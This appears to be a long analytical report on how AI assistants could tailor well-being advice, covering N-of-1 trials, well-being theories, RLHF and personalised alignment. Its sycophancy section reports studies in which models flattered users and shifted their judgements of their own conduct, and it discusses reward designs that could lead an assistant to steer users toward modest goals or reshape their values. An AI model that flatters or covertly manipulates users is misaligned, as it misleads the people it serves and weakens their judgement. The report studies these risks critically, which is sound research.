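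Ordinary statistical tests can mislead when they treat each evening's rating as independent. A bad Tuesday often leads to a bad Wednesday, so seven ratings from one week contain less information than seven unrelated ratings. De Carvalho, Simões and colleagues (2025), in *N-of-1 trials in clinical research*, warn that ignoring this can make an effect appear where there is none, or hide a real one. Researchers can model the dependence between days or compare weekly averages, as in the example below.

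### Combining her results with other people's

Suppose her weekly averages came out like this.

| Pair | Without walks | With walks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 6.8 | +1.5 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 6.7 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 7.4 | +2.0 |
| 4 | 6.7 | 7.5 | +0.8 |
| Mean | 6.1 | 7.1 | +1.0 |

A gain of one point is five times the average effect of 0.2 points in the invented walking trial. But her weeks also vary for reasons unrelated to walking. Suppose her weekly averages have a standard deviation of 0.8 when her routine stays the same. Each week then has a variance of 0.64, and the difference between two weeks has a variance of 1.28. Averaging four differences divides that variance by four, to 0.32. The standard error, which is the typical size of the estimate's error, is the square root of 0.32, or about 0.57. A 95% interval around her result runs from about −0.1 to 2.1, so her true gain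 could be close to zero or twice what she saw.

Eight weeks is also too short for a simple count to show whether walking helps. Four coin tosses can fall in 16 ways, so even if the walking week had been better in all four pairs, there would be a 1 in 16 chance of that result if walking made no difference.

She can estimate her own effect better by combining her result with what researchers know about other people. Suppose the population trial used the same scale, and that true effects average 0.2 points across people with a standard deviation of 0.4, the larger of the two spreads considered earlier. Before she starts, this distribution describes what her own effect might be, and statisticians call it a prior. *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials* (Araujo, Julious and Senn, 2016) gives the formula for updating it, which weights each source by its precision, or 1 divided by its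 variance.

- The population finding has a variance of 0.4², or 0.16, so its precision is 6.25.
- Her own result has a variance of 0.32, so its precision is 3.125.
- The combined estimate is (6.25 × 0.2 + 3.125 × 1.0) ÷ 9.375, which is about 0.47 points.
- Its standard deviation is 1 ÷ √9.375, or about 0.33 points.

This is shrinkage again, applied to one person instead of a group of 40. Her result gets a third of the weight, and the average effect in other people gets two-thirds. Assuming bell curves, the chance that walking helps her rises from 69% to 92%. If she had seen a loss of half a point, the combined estimate would have been close to zero, and she would have had little reason to think walking was bad for her.

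Her own data would need eight pairs, or 16 weeks, to count as much as the population finding.

The weight also depends on how much people really differ. The table keeps her observed gain at 1.0 and the population average at 0.2.

| Standard deviation of true effects | Weight on her own result | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3% | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 33% | 0.47 |
| 0.8 | 67% | 0.73 |

If walking affects everyone almost equally, she will learn little from eight weeks of diary-keeping that the population trial hadn't already shown. The volunteers in the drug absorption study that Dawid and Senn described differed this little in their responses.

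To find out which row is right, researchers can run the same N-of-1 trial on many people. Suppose 200 people complete her eight-week trial, and their individual results have a variance of 0.48. If random variation between each person's weeks accounts for 0.32, the remaining 0.16 is real variation in effects, or a standard deviation of 0.4. Pooling the trials also gives the average effect and improves each participant's estimate by using data from the others. Konigorski and colleagues say that using other participants' data this way makes sense only if the participants are similar enough for their effects to share a common distribution.

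The prior can also use what she has said about herself. In the earlier example, poor sleepers gained 0.5 points on average, and sleep explained 19% of the variation in effects. Since she sleeps badly, her estimate could start at 0.5 instead of 0.2, and the results from her eight weeks would then raise it to about 0.64. People who favour personal experiments can therefore use the same calculation as people who favour averages or narrower groups.

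In the earlier example, being able to stop after learning the exact effect of walking raised the average later gain from 0.20 to 0.28 points. Using the combined estimate after the eight-week trial to decide whether to stop would raise it to 0.22. The trial is worth more when the decision is close. If the time she spent walking were worth 0.25 points to her, she could expect a later net gain of about 0.07 points with the trial, half of what she could expect if she knew the exact effect. These figures assume that walking continues to affect her as it did during the trial.

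### Trials run by phone

Phone apps can now do most of the work of running these trials. StudyU, which Konigorski and colleagues helped to develop, assigns the periods, sends reminders, collects the ratings and stores the data for researchers. Another app, StudyMe, lets people design their own trials.

*Evaluation of two easy-to-implement digital breathing interventions* (Vetter, Kurth and Konigorski, 2026) reports a study of 76 junior doctors in Germany that used StudyU. Each doctor chose one of two short breathing exercises, did it daily in alternate weeks for four weeks, and rated their stress every day from 1 to 10. On average, stress was 0.18 points lower in the weeks with one exercise and 0.07 points lower with the other, and both results were compatible with no effect. Individual estimates ranged from 3.0 points less stress to 3.1 points more. Vetter and colleagues conclude that 31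 of the 76 doctors benefited, some of them substantially.

The data do not support such a confident conclusion. The 31 are all the doctors whose estimated stress was lower in the exercise weeks. It was higher for 25 others, and chance could easily produce that split. Only two of the individual 95% intervals excluded zero, one for a doctor who seemed to benefit and one for a doctor who seemed to get worse. We would expect two or three by chance even if the exercises had no effect on anybody. Vetter and colleagues calculated each doctor's estimate separately, without shrinkage, from an average of only about 15 ratings. If a doctor's daily stress varies with a standard deviation of 2 points, an estimate from so few ratings has a standard error of about 1 point, and among dozens of doctors a few estimates will be off by much more. If an app sent each doctor the unshrunk result, some would be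 told that breathing exercises greatly reduce their stress and others would be told to avoid them, mostly because of chance.

### Apps that keep testing

Unlike a trial, which ends, an app or assistant could keep learning about the user for as long as she uses it. In a micro-randomised trial, the app randomises what it does each time it might act, for example whether it suggests a walk this afternoon. *Assessing Real-Time Moderation for Developing Adaptive Mobile Health Interventions for Medical Interns* describes a trial with doctors in their first year of work. The researchers re-randomised the interns' phone notifications every week for 26 weeks. Notifications arrived at 3 pm, the app asked about mood between 5 and 10 pm, and wristbands recorded sleep and steps. In *Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Stabilizing Sleep Hours of Japanese Workers*, Takeuchi, Ishizawa and colleagues (2024)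 used the same kind of design to test whether feedback about sleep improved people's sleep habits.

A micro-randomised trial usually estimates the average short-term effect of sending a prompt, and whether that effect depends on circumstances such as how someone slept. This is different from the effect of doing what the prompt suggests. If every five prompts lead to one extra walk, and each walk raises that evening's mood by 0.5 points, the average effect of a prompt is only 0.1 points. Researchers have to pool data from many people to detect an effect that small. If an app tossed a coin each week for half a year to decide whether to send one user prompts, and her weekly averages varied as before, its estimate of the effect on her would have a standard error of about 0.3 points.

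A bandit algorithm instead aims to choose well while it learns. The name comes from a gambler facing several slot machines, or one-armed bandits, who must decide whether to keep playing the one that has paid best so far or try the others. Konigorski and colleagues describe a method called Thompson sampling, in which the chance of choosing an option equals the current probability that it is the best. For the woman in the example, the population finding gives walking a 69% chance of being better than her usual routine, so an assistant using this method would start with a 69% chance of suggesting a walking week. After the eight weeks shown above, that chance would be 92%.

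This spares her from spending half her weeks on an option that is probably worse, but she learns less about how much walking helps. The standard error of the estimated effect would be 0.36 points if she walked in 10 of 20 weeks, but 0.60 if she walked in 18, because she would have only two weeks without walks for comparison. The algorithm could also be slow to detect a change. Once it calculated a 99% probability that walking was better, it would schedule a week off only about once every two years, and might miss that she had stopped enjoying her walks in winter.

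### What an ordinary chat leaves out

Most assistants receive much weaker evidence than any of these methods provide. A user asks for advice during a bad week, the assistant suggests a daily walk, and ten days later she writes that she feels much better. Suppose her weeks usually average 6.5 and vary independently of each other, and she asked for help in a week that averaged 5.5. We would expect her next week to average 6.5 whatever she did. She would appear to gain a full point, as much as in her eight-week trial, even if the advice had no effect.

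The message also lacks a comparison week, a fixed question or a record of how often she walked. Users who felt no better may never mention it, and some who felt better will say so partly to be polite. An assistant that stored such messages as facts about what works for her would become more confident but no more accurate. It could do much better by offering to toss the coin, asking the same question every evening, and keeping the answers from one conversation to the next. She might reasonably refuse, since she came for advice and the test would take two months of daily effort.

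### Carry-over, expectations and the burden of tracking

Even a well-run trial can give the wrong answer if the effects of one period last into the next, which researchers call carry-over. Suppose walking raises her ratings by 0.6 points, and half of that persists through the following week. Comparing the walking week with the week after it would show a gain of only 0.3. Longer washout periods help, but they lengthen the trial. Benefits that build slowly are a bigger problem. Konigorski and colleagues note that in a year-long exercise programme, most of the improvement in aerobic fitness typically comes in the first three months. A trial that switches every week could detect a better mood on the day of a walk but would largely miss the effect of being fitter.

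Her expectations are another difficulty. She knows which weeks have the walks, and she may rate those evenings higher because she hopes the walks are working. Konigorski and colleagues say that such a trial can still give a fair estimate, but of the combined effect of walking and knowing that she is walking. That estimate is useful to her in one way, since she would always know that she was walking. But some of the benefit might come from the novelty of the experiment, and that part would fade.

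Expectations also affect how people read their results. In *Feasibility, Acceptability, and Influence of mHealth-Supported N-of-1 Trials* (Kravitz, Aguilera and colleagues, 2020), American volunteers tested deep breathing, a gratitude journal, physical activity or acts of kindness for 30 days. Afterwards, 68% of those who remembered being confident at the start thought their results showed a worthwhile benefit, compared with 53% of the others. People's enthusiasm for the activity depended more on how they interpreted their results than on the results themselves. An assistant could explain which conclusions the results support, and ask about the user's expectations before the trial instead of after it.

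Many people drop out or never start. Of the 447 people who enrolled in that study, 259 completed the final survey, and volunteers returned about 70% of their daily ratings on average. Vetter and colleagues recruited about 1% of the doctors they invited. Konigorski and colleagues describe a trial in which 54 children with inflammatory bowel disease were to alternate between two diets over four eight-week periods. Only 24 finished all four periods, and 21 dropped out before completing each diet once. The children who finished had better results than those who left, partly because families gave up on diets that weren't helping. An average based only on people who finish will therefore tend to make the treatment look better than it is.

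People who do finish may not follow the result. Goodwin, Chandereng and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Personalized Trial for Stress Management Compared to Standard of Care*, asked people with high stress to try mindfulness, yoga and brisk walking in two-week blocks. Participants rated their stress three times a day for 18 weeks, which comes to 378 requests. Each then received a report naming the technique that had reduced their stress most, but only 41 of 81 chose that technique afterwards. Some may simply have preferred walking, which was the most popular choice. Ignoring the report was not necessarily a mistake either, because one of three equally good techniques will always come out ahead by luck. (Whether such trials leave people better off than ordinary advice is a separate question.)

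The tracking itself can also change how someone feels. A person who scores her day every evening may start to notice small pleasures, or may brood over low scores. This doesn't affect the comparison if it shifts her ratings equally in both kinds of week, but it does if she feels guilty about low scores only in the weeks when she is supposed to be improving. She would also have tested walking only while keeping a diary, so the result may not hold once she stops keeping it, as most people eventually do.

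### Which decisions can be tested

Mirza and colleagues say that the method best suits treatments that start and stop working quickly. Araujo and colleagues add that the condition should be long-lasting and the effects reversible, because otherwise repeated switching will be impossible or misleading. The table applies these tests to choices the user might ask about.

| Choice | Can she switch back and forth? | What a trial could show |
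|---|---|---|
| A daily walk | Yes | Changes in mood and sleep within days |
| An earlier bedtime | Yes, allowing several days to adjust | Changes in sleep and energy |
| Lunch with a friend twice a week | Yes, if friends are free | Changes in mood, but not whether friendships deepen |
| A meditation course | Only partly, as she can't unlearn it | Effects of daily practice, but not of the course itself |
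| A promotion | Rarely | At most, what one temporary spell in the job is like |
| A move to another city | Not without great expense | What a short stay is like |
| A divorce | No | Almost nothing about life afterwards |

Large decisions cannot be tested through repeated trials on one person. Nobody can assign them by coin toss for a week at a time, their effects take years to appear, and the first attempt changes what a second would be like. A couple who separate for three months and then reunite do not return to the marriage they had before, so a second separation would not repeat the first.

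A user can still test some parts of a large decision. If she is thinking of moving to a cheaper town an hour away, she could rent a room there for a few separate weeks and compare her evenings with those at home. She would find out whether she minds the journey, and perhaps whether she sleeps better away from the ring road, but not whether she would have friends there in three years.

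## The view that the user's values decide what counts as help

Suppose the woman who works from home has a comfortable job that leaves her evenings free, but is thinking of giving it up to train as a midwife. An assistant with a perfect model of her forecasts her average scores on six measures of well-being over the next twenty years, both if she keeps her job and if she leaves to train.

| Average score, 0 to 10 | Keeps her job | Becomes a midwife |
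|---|---|---|
| Good mood | 7 | 6 |
| Absorption in what she is doing | 6 | 8 |
| Closeness to family and friends | 8 | 5 |
| Sense of meaning | 5 | 9 |
| Accomplishment | 6 | 8 |
| Satisfaction with life | 7 | 7 |

The forecast contains both of her potential outcomes, so averages, narrower groups and personal trials could add nothing to it. She would still have to decide whether gaining four points of meaning is worth losing three points of closeness. People who hold the fifth view say that evidence cannot settle that question, however much there is, and that an assistant should go by her own values.

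Some choices involve no such trade-off. If an earlier bedtime improved all six scores and she didn't mind going to bed earlier, the assistant could recommend it without any theory of a good life. But many people in Anthropic's sample asked about careers or relationships, and choosing between jobs or partners often improves one score and lowers another.

Research findings still matter on this view, and the user's values help determine which ones are relevant. If she cares most about her friends, she needs to know how shift work affects friendships, and a study of midwives' average mood is of little use to her.

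### Three theories of well-being

Philosophers separate things that are good in themselves from things that are good only because of what they lead to. Gabriel and colleagues describe three main theories of what is good in itself for a person.

According to hedonism, well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain, and a friendship or a degree is good for someone only if it improves that balance. A hedonist would look mainly at the first row of the table and tell her to keep her job. The American philosopher Robert Nozick challenged this view in 1974 by imagining a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Many people say they would refuse to plug in because they want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them. She might likewise want to deliver babies, not just enjoy the illusion of having done so.

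Desire theories equate well-being with getting what one wants, so each person decides what makes their life go well. But the user's desires conflict. Every January for three years she has opened the application form and closed it again, which suggests that she prefers her job. When a friend asks what she wants her life as a whole to be like, she describes a midwife's life. Some desire theorists would go by her ideal preferences, the ones she would have if she were fully informed and had time to think clearly. The forecast gives her the information, but she could study it for a week and still be torn. Gabriel and colleagues add that desire theories struggle to explain good surprises, since people can benefit from things they never knew they wanted.

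According to objective list theories, certain things, such as knowledge and deep relationships, are good for people however they feel about them. Midwifery would bring the user more accomplishment, while her present job would bring her more closeness. Including both on the list doesn't show her how to weigh them. Someone also has to decide what goes on the list, and whether to disregard a user who disagrees with it.

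Researchers who only measure well-being still face these disputes, because each measure fits one theory better than the others. Tracking mood by phone measures roughly what a hedonist cares about. A life satisfaction question lets people apply their own standards, which is closer to a desire theory, and a scale that covers meaning and competence resembles an objective list. An assistant that recommends whatever raises one of these scores is in effect favoring the theory that score fits best.

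All three theories also concern only what is good for her. She may believe that midwifery would make her own life slightly worse and choose it anyway, because the hospital in her town is short of midwives. An assistant that considered only her well-being would treat that reason as a mistake.

### Does well-being mean the same thing for everyone?

The philosopher Anna Alexandrova argues in *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being* (2017) that "well-being" means different things in different contexts. For example, a nurse who asks a patient how she is doing the morning after an operation wants to know about pain and appetite, while an old friend who asks the same question over dinner wants to know how her life is going. She could truthfully answer "fine" to the nurse but not to the friend. Alexandrova doubts that a single theory could serve every science of well-being and recommends narrower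 theories for particular groups and situations, such as one for children.

If she is right, an assistant must work out which question a user is asking before it looks for evidence. Studies of momentary mood are useful to someone who wants to feel calmer before bed tonight, but of little use to someone deciding whether to change career. Both questions can come up in the same conversation, and a message that begins "I'm exhausted" may be a request for help with sleep or the start of a discussion about quitting a job.

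In *The Pursuit of Unhappiness* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Haybron argues that well-being consists largely in fulfilling the self one has, including one's emotional make-up. Some people thrive on emergencies and grow listless in a quiet office, while others are the opposite, and neither group is mistaken. A life that suits most people could therefore be bad for this woman even if she had no unusual opinions about what matters.

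Haybron's account gives the fifth view only partial support. It counts against applying one standard to everybody, but it also means that users can be wrong about what would be good for them. Haybron thinks people often are wrong about this and can even misjudge how happy they are. If so, asking the user about her values won't be enough, and evidence about how she responds becomes important again. She might learn more about her own nature from watching a midwife work a few night shifts than from an evening of reflection.

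### What a personalised assistant could aim at

Personalised alignment means fitting an AI system's behaviour to an individual user's values, preferences or interests. These can conflict. Suppose a user writes to the assistant late one night, "Tell me I'm being silly and should stay where I am."

An assistant that followed her stated preferences would do as she asked. One that followed her considered values would consult what she has said in calmer moments. For example, she may have said that she would regret never having tried, but that she wants to be home when her son gets back from school. The assistant might reply that these wishes conflict and ask whether part-time training is possible. An assistant that aimed at her long-term interests would form its own opinion of what would be good for her over the years, and might press it on her even if she disagreed.

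Considered values seem the best target for a decision like this, but they are hard to discover. Gabriel and colleagues point out that people's preferences can be inconsistent, and that some users have no strong preferences while others lack the words to express them. They suggest that an assistant could offer several plans that make different trade-offs between the user's goals and let her choose. That would suit the midwifery decision well, because the user could respond to a concrete plan for part-time training more easily than to a question about how much she values meaning.

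Other researchers doubt that preferences should be the basic target at all. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, criticise what they call the preferentist approach, in which an AI system aligned with one person tries to satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible, and a system aligned with many people does the same for their combined preferences. They object that preferences often result from deeper values, some of which may not be comparable on a single scale. The user's difficulty in weighing meaning against closeness could be an example, in which case the assistant cannot discover how much of one she would trade for the other, because there is no fixed amount. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align an assistant with standards suited to its social role, which the people affected could negotiate and agree on. For an adviser, such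 standards might include pointing out a consequence the user has overlooked, even if she would prefer not to hear it.

In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) think personalisation could transform how people find and use information, but warn that it could reinforce people's biases, reduce them to their group identities and narrow the range of information they see. They propose that users be able to tailor an assistant within limits set by governments and by the company that provides it.

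An assistant that reduces people to their identities risks relying on population averages again. If it knows that the user is a 34-year-old mother and that most mothers of her age put security first, it may assume that she does too. Researchers make a similar inference about effects when they narrow a trial's results to people like the user. A wrong guess about her values is harder to notice than one about effects, because no later measurement will contradict it. The assistant can and should ask her what she values.

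When an assistant doesn't know a user's values, it can still avoid imposing an average. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Taylor Sorensen and colleagues describe several ways for a model to reflect people's disagreements. It can present the range of reasonable answers, which they call Overton pluralism. It can be steerable, answering from a particular point of view when asked. Or its answers can match the distribution of opinion in a population.

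When a user asks for personal advice, an assistant would do better to describe the reasonable answers first, and then reason from her values once she has explained them. Matching the distribution of opinion would be a strange way to advise her, because the advice she got would depend on chance. If 70% of people would tell her to keep her job, the assistant would say so in 70% of conversations and encourage her to leave in the rest.

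### How averages get into an assistant's values

However, the assistant's developers have already trained it to favour some kinds of advice, and averages affect that training in at least three ways.

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of writing, which already contains findings about well-being in self-help articles, research summaries and years of advice from public forums. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested two OpenAI models on posts from a Reddit forum about self-discipline in *When AI Gives Advice*, and acknowledged that the models might have seen some of the posts in training. A journalist who lists the habits of happy people is passing on average findings, often without saying that they are averages, and assumes that readers want to be happier more than they want whatever they would have to give up for those habits. A model trained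 on thousands of such articles will tend to give advice that rests on the same assumption, although nobody at the company that trained it chose that assumption.

Developers then train the model on people's judgements, usually by a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters read two answers to a question and choose the better one. From many such choices, the developers fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score, r. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is:

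P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose answer A advises someone to keep a secure job, answer B advises following a vocation, and 70% of raters prefer A. The formula fits these choices if A scores 0.85 higher than B. The other 30% may have chosen B because they have different values, but the reward model gives each answer only one score, so it treats their disagreement as noise.

In the last stage, the developers adjust the assistant to give answers with high scores, and penalise it for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If it originally gave A and B equally often, it does best under the penalty by multiplying the odds of A by e^(0.85 ÷ β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 1, it would give A 70% of the time, as often as raters preferred it. With β at 0.2, it would give A 99% of the time, so the preference of seven raters in ten would determine the advice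 that nearly every user gets.

The user can reduce the influence of the average rater's values by explaining what she cares about, though those values will still matter most for whatever she leaves out. The reward model scores an answer together with the conversation that led to it, and most raters would probably prefer B for a user who says she would trade some happiness for meaningful work.

The results also depend on what developers ask the raters. Kumar and colleagues recruited people with experience of giving advice, such as teachers and counsellors, to judge answers to 50 of the forum posts. The raters ranked both models' answers above the forum's own most popular replies, and the gap widened when the question was about long-term benefit. Small changes in the wording also changed the models' ranking. The judgments about long-term benefit were still guesses, since nobody checked what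 happened to the people who wrote the posts. In a separate survey of 148 undergraduates, many would rather discuss a personal problem with a friend-like assistant or an ordinary chatbot than with one that acted as a coach. Their preferences varied with their well-being and their trust in AI, so a style chosen for the average user would not suit everyone.

Finally, a developer could reward the assistant directly for raising users' scores on a well-being scale. This would not be neutral, even though the scores come from the users themselves, because the developer chooses the scale. If the reward were average mood, and less demanding jobs tended to improve people's moods, training would favour advice to keep such jobs. If the reward were a sense of meaning, training might favour the opposite advice. In either case, the assistant could give the advice without mentioning the finding behind it,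 so a user would have no chance to reply that she cares about something else.

### Would deferring to users reward flattery?

The main objection to relying on users' own judgement is that people like to hear that they are right. If an assistant learns what users value from what they approve of, it may learn to flatter them or agree with them excessively, which researchers call sycophancy.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that, across 11 leading models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One set of questions consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. They chose only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

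They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. After eight exchanges, those who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers as 9% better and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. In the experiments that used imagined conflicts, neither making the answers less warm and human-like nor telling participants that an AI had written them reduced the effect on people's judgement.

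Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval because they found that people often took neutral answers as approval. So the experiment doesn't show how flattery compares with a balanced answer. No community had judged the participants' own disputes, and some participants may have been right. But flattery clearly changed people's opinions of their own conduct, and they liked being flattered. A developer who trained an assistant on users' ratings would probably make it more sycophantic.

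*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) is more reassuring. In an experiment with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision, AI advice moved people away from their initial leanings on average, which most of the experts surveyed had not expected. The model was sycophantic, and making it more so weakened the effect, but the information in its advice usually outweighed the flattery. Participants did not prefer greater sycophancy.

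The two results are compatible on the main point, since an ordinary assistant may broaden someone's thinking overall but less than a franker one would. They differ on whether people prefer flattery, perhaps because it is more welcome in a quarrel with a sister than in a choice between investments. But moving away from an initial leaning isn't always an improvement. If the user leans towards midwifery for reasons she has thought about for years, advice that moves her back towards the typical choice could again reflect the influence of the average.

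This objection is much stronger against stated preferences than against considered values. If asked in advance, most people would probably want an adviser to tell them when they are wrong. An assistant could ask a user at the start whether she wants to be challenged, and then keep to her answer when she later asks for reassurance.

An assistant can influence even a user's considered values, so they don't completely avoid the problem. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that personalised systems can shape people's preferences and values over time instead of adapting to them. Gabriel and colleagues warn that it may become hard to tell whether an assistant has improved a user's life or the user has adapted to the assistant. If the user comes to share the assistant's opinion of midwifery after a year of conversations, her agreement is weak evidence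 that the opinion was right for her.

### An assistant trained for long-term well-being

In *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) want companies to offer at least one mode that aims at users' long-term well-being instead of their immediate approval. Users would have to opt in, and the ordinary assistant would remain available for tasks such as coding and summarising. Those who did could choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks a problem through with them, or a coach that challenges them. When the assistant disagreed with a user, it would briefly explain why, citing her own goals or the evidence, and she could overrule it.

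Anderson and colleagues illustrate the problem with someone who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable reply the first time, but repeating it for weeks can delay an honest look at the situation. A rater who sees only one reply at a time will not penalise the repetition. They describe three kinds of training signal that could do better than ratings of single replies.

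1. The cheapest is to score each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping the user to live with uncertainty or to consider another person's perspective. Researchers would still have to check that these features predict outcomes that matter.
2. A more expensive method is to train a second model to predict from part of a conversation how things will eventually turn out, and to reward the assistant according to the prediction.
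3. The most expensive is to follow users up and compare whole series of conversations, favouring those that end in less regret or greater clarity.

This would deal with much of the flattery problem, because an answer that pleased a user tonight would earn no reward if she regretted it in a month. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, also want developers to look beyond immediate satisfaction. But they say that anyone who does so must state whose welfare the system promotes, over what period and according to which values. The proposed mode leaves important parts of all three unspecified.

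Even when the forecast is perfect, the choice of measure could reverse the advice. Anderson and colleagues suggest evaluating the mode in studies with established questionnaires, such as the PERMA Profiler and the Satisfaction with Life Scale, along with outcomes specific to the decision. PERMA covers positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment, which correspond to the first five rows of the midwifery table. If these count equally, midwifery scores higher than her present job, by 7.2 to 6.4. On life satisfaction the two lives are tied. If she thinks closeness to other people should count for half of the PERMA total, with the other four sharing the rest equally, her present job scores higher, by 7.0 to 6.4.

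The length of the follow-up matters too. Anderson and colleagues suggest contacting users days or weeks later, which may be long enough for the person waiting on a text message. But six weeks into a midwifery course, the student would probably be tired, short of money and behind on her reading, even if she would love the work five years later. A reward based on that follow-up would teach the assistant to discourage demanding changes. Waiting five years would be a fairer test of the course, but by then the developers would have replaced the model several times, and her answers would also reflect everything else that had happened to her.

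Predicting the outcome, as in the second kind of signal, avoids the wait. But the model could learn to predict outcomes only from what happened to earlier users, so its forecast for her would be roughly the average outcome among people whose conversations resembled hers, even if the company describes it as her long-term interest.

### Would the reward be an average over users?

Anderson and colleagues do not specify how to combine different users' outcomes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, developers adjust a system to maximize its average reward across all conversations. Suppose 1,000 users ask about leaving a comfortable job for a demanding one and give the assistant the same information. If it encourages them, 600 will become 0.5 points less satisfied with life and 400 will become 0.6 points more satisfied. Satisfaction would fall by an average of 0.06 points, so training would teach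 the assistant to discourage all 1,000.

Training an assistant on average reward can encourage it to personalise its advice, as long as users can tell it something that predicts how they will respond. If a question about night work separated the two groups perfectly, the assistant would get a higher average reward by asking it and encouraging only the 400, for an average gain of 0.24 points. However, reliable predictors of this kind are rare.

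Developers would find it hard to avoid pooling users, because one conversation has such a small effect on a person's life. Suppose a better way of giving advice raised life satisfaction by 0.02 points, a tenth of the average effect in the walking example. Detecting that would take a trial of about 310,000 people, 100 times as many as in the walking trial. Developers could learn almost nothing from a single user's follow-up answers about whether the advice had helped her.

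Pooling people's outcomes is less of a problem than scoring everyone by the same standard. The developers could let each user decide what to count. A user might say at the start that closeness to her family matters most and meaningful work second, and the developers would later ask her about those. The assistant would still learn from thousands of other people which advice tends to help, but "help" would mean progress towards what each of them had chosen. In *Teleology-Driven Affective Computing*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025) go further and propose inferring each person's concerns from detailed records of their goals, actions and emotions in daily life. Users wouldn't have to explain themselves, but they would give up considerable privacy, and the assistant would be more likely to misjudge what they care about.

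With personal goals, however, the assistant could earn the reward in a new way, by steering users towards modest goals that they are likely to reach. Regret has a similar weakness, because someone who never trains as a midwife may not find out what she missed, and so may not regret it. Developers would have to check whether users' goals became less ambitious the longer they used the mode.

They would also have to resist their employer's interests. Denton and colleagues recall that companies that recommend videos and posts once aimed for clicks and later turned to "long-term value", which they mostly measured by whether people kept using the service. But people may keep using a service because they are addicted to it. If users paid monthly for a well-being mode, the company could likewise end up judging it by whether they kept subscribing.

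Critics of the proposal worry most about paternalism, or interfering with someone's choices for their own good. Anderson and colleagues reply that users can choose the mode, see its reasons and overrule it, though they admit that defaults and labels can still steer people. These protections work well when the user can see the assistant's influence. If it tells her that midwives in her area work two weekends a month and reminds her that she wanted weekends with her son, she can answer that she has changed her mind. They do less when the influence is hidden, as when an assistant never mentions part-time courses because users who took them reported lower moods at the six-week follow-up. Anderson and colleagues would require companies to disclose what each mode aims to improve, but she would be better protected if she could also change that aim.

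## Do patterns in daily well-being differ from person to person, and do they last?

An assistant needs some idea of which parts of a user's own life go with whatever she values. The woman at the start of this report, who works from home, asked whether she would be happier with less social media. Her evenings online may be among her best or her worst. Studies of other people can help the assistant guess which only if people's daily patterns are fairly alike.

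Researchers can check whether patterns differ and last by measuring many people many times. If most individuals show about the same within-person association as the group, an assistant can rely on the group's. If people differ but each person's pattern lasts, a few weeks of the user's own records would show something that no study of other people could. If people differ and each person's pattern also keeps changing, neither the group average nor the user's older records will help much in predicting the user's well-being next month.

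### One spreadsheet, read two ways

Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, reanalysed six American and Dutch studies that had measured the same people dozens or hundreds of times. In one, 78 people, 43 with depression or an anxiety disorder and 35 healthy, rated their mood and symptoms on a slider from 0 to 100, four times a day for 30 days. They gave about 130 answers each.

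In a spreadsheet like the earlier one for physical activity, each row would hold one person's answers for the month, and each column would hold the answers all 78 people would have given in a single survey. Fisher and colleagues calculated the correlations between symptoms for every row and for 78 randomly chosen columns. Because the rows and columns come from the same people answering the same questions, this comparison is fairer than one between a survey and a separate diary study.

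The table gives the mean correlations, with their standard deviations in brackets.

| | Many people, one occasion | One person, many occasions |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood and loss of pleasure | 0.75 (0.07) | 0.47 (0.23) |
| Depressed mood and worry | 0.71 (0.08) | 0.40 (0.22) |
| Fear and avoiding activities | 0.46 (0.11) | 0.23 (0.23) |

In all three cases, symptoms went together much more closely across people than within a typical person. The choice of participants probably explains part of the gap. By the mixing formula from the drinking example, a within-person correlation of 0.47 can produce a correlation of 0.75 across people on a single occasion only if more than half of the variance lies between people. Combining patients, who tend to have both symptoms, with healthy volunteers, who tend to have neither, creates a lot of variance between people. A survey of healthy people alone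 might have found a weaker correlation, even if each person's symptoms rose and fell together just as closely.

Group and individual results agreed better for positive and negative mood. In four of the five comparisons, the correlation across people was within 0.1 of the average correlation within a person. Among patients waiting to start treatment for depression, for example, the correlation was −0.26 across people and averaged −0.33 within a person. Group results therefore describe the average person well in only some cases, and a researcher has to measure both to identify them.

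### How much of the variation is chance?

The average may still not describe most people. Fisher and colleagues argue that individuals vary far more than groups do, and they support this with two sets of figures, one much weaker than the other.

The weaker set concerns the ratings themselves. Across 15 measures, the standard deviation for individuals was on average 7.85 times the one for groups. For depressed mood, it was 22.01 for individuals and 2.77 for groups. The 2.77 appears to be how much the average rating of all 78 people moved from one occasion to the next. It can hardly be how much the participants differed from one another on a given occasion, since patients and healthy people would differ by far more than three points out of 100.

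An average of 78 ratings will be steadier than a single rating. If single ratings vary independently with a standard deviation of 22 points, their average will have a standard deviation of 22 ÷ √78, or about 2.5 points, which is close to the reported 2.77. The number of participants therefore explains most of the ratio. With 780 similar people, the ratio would have been about 28, even though each person's moods would have varied just as much as before.

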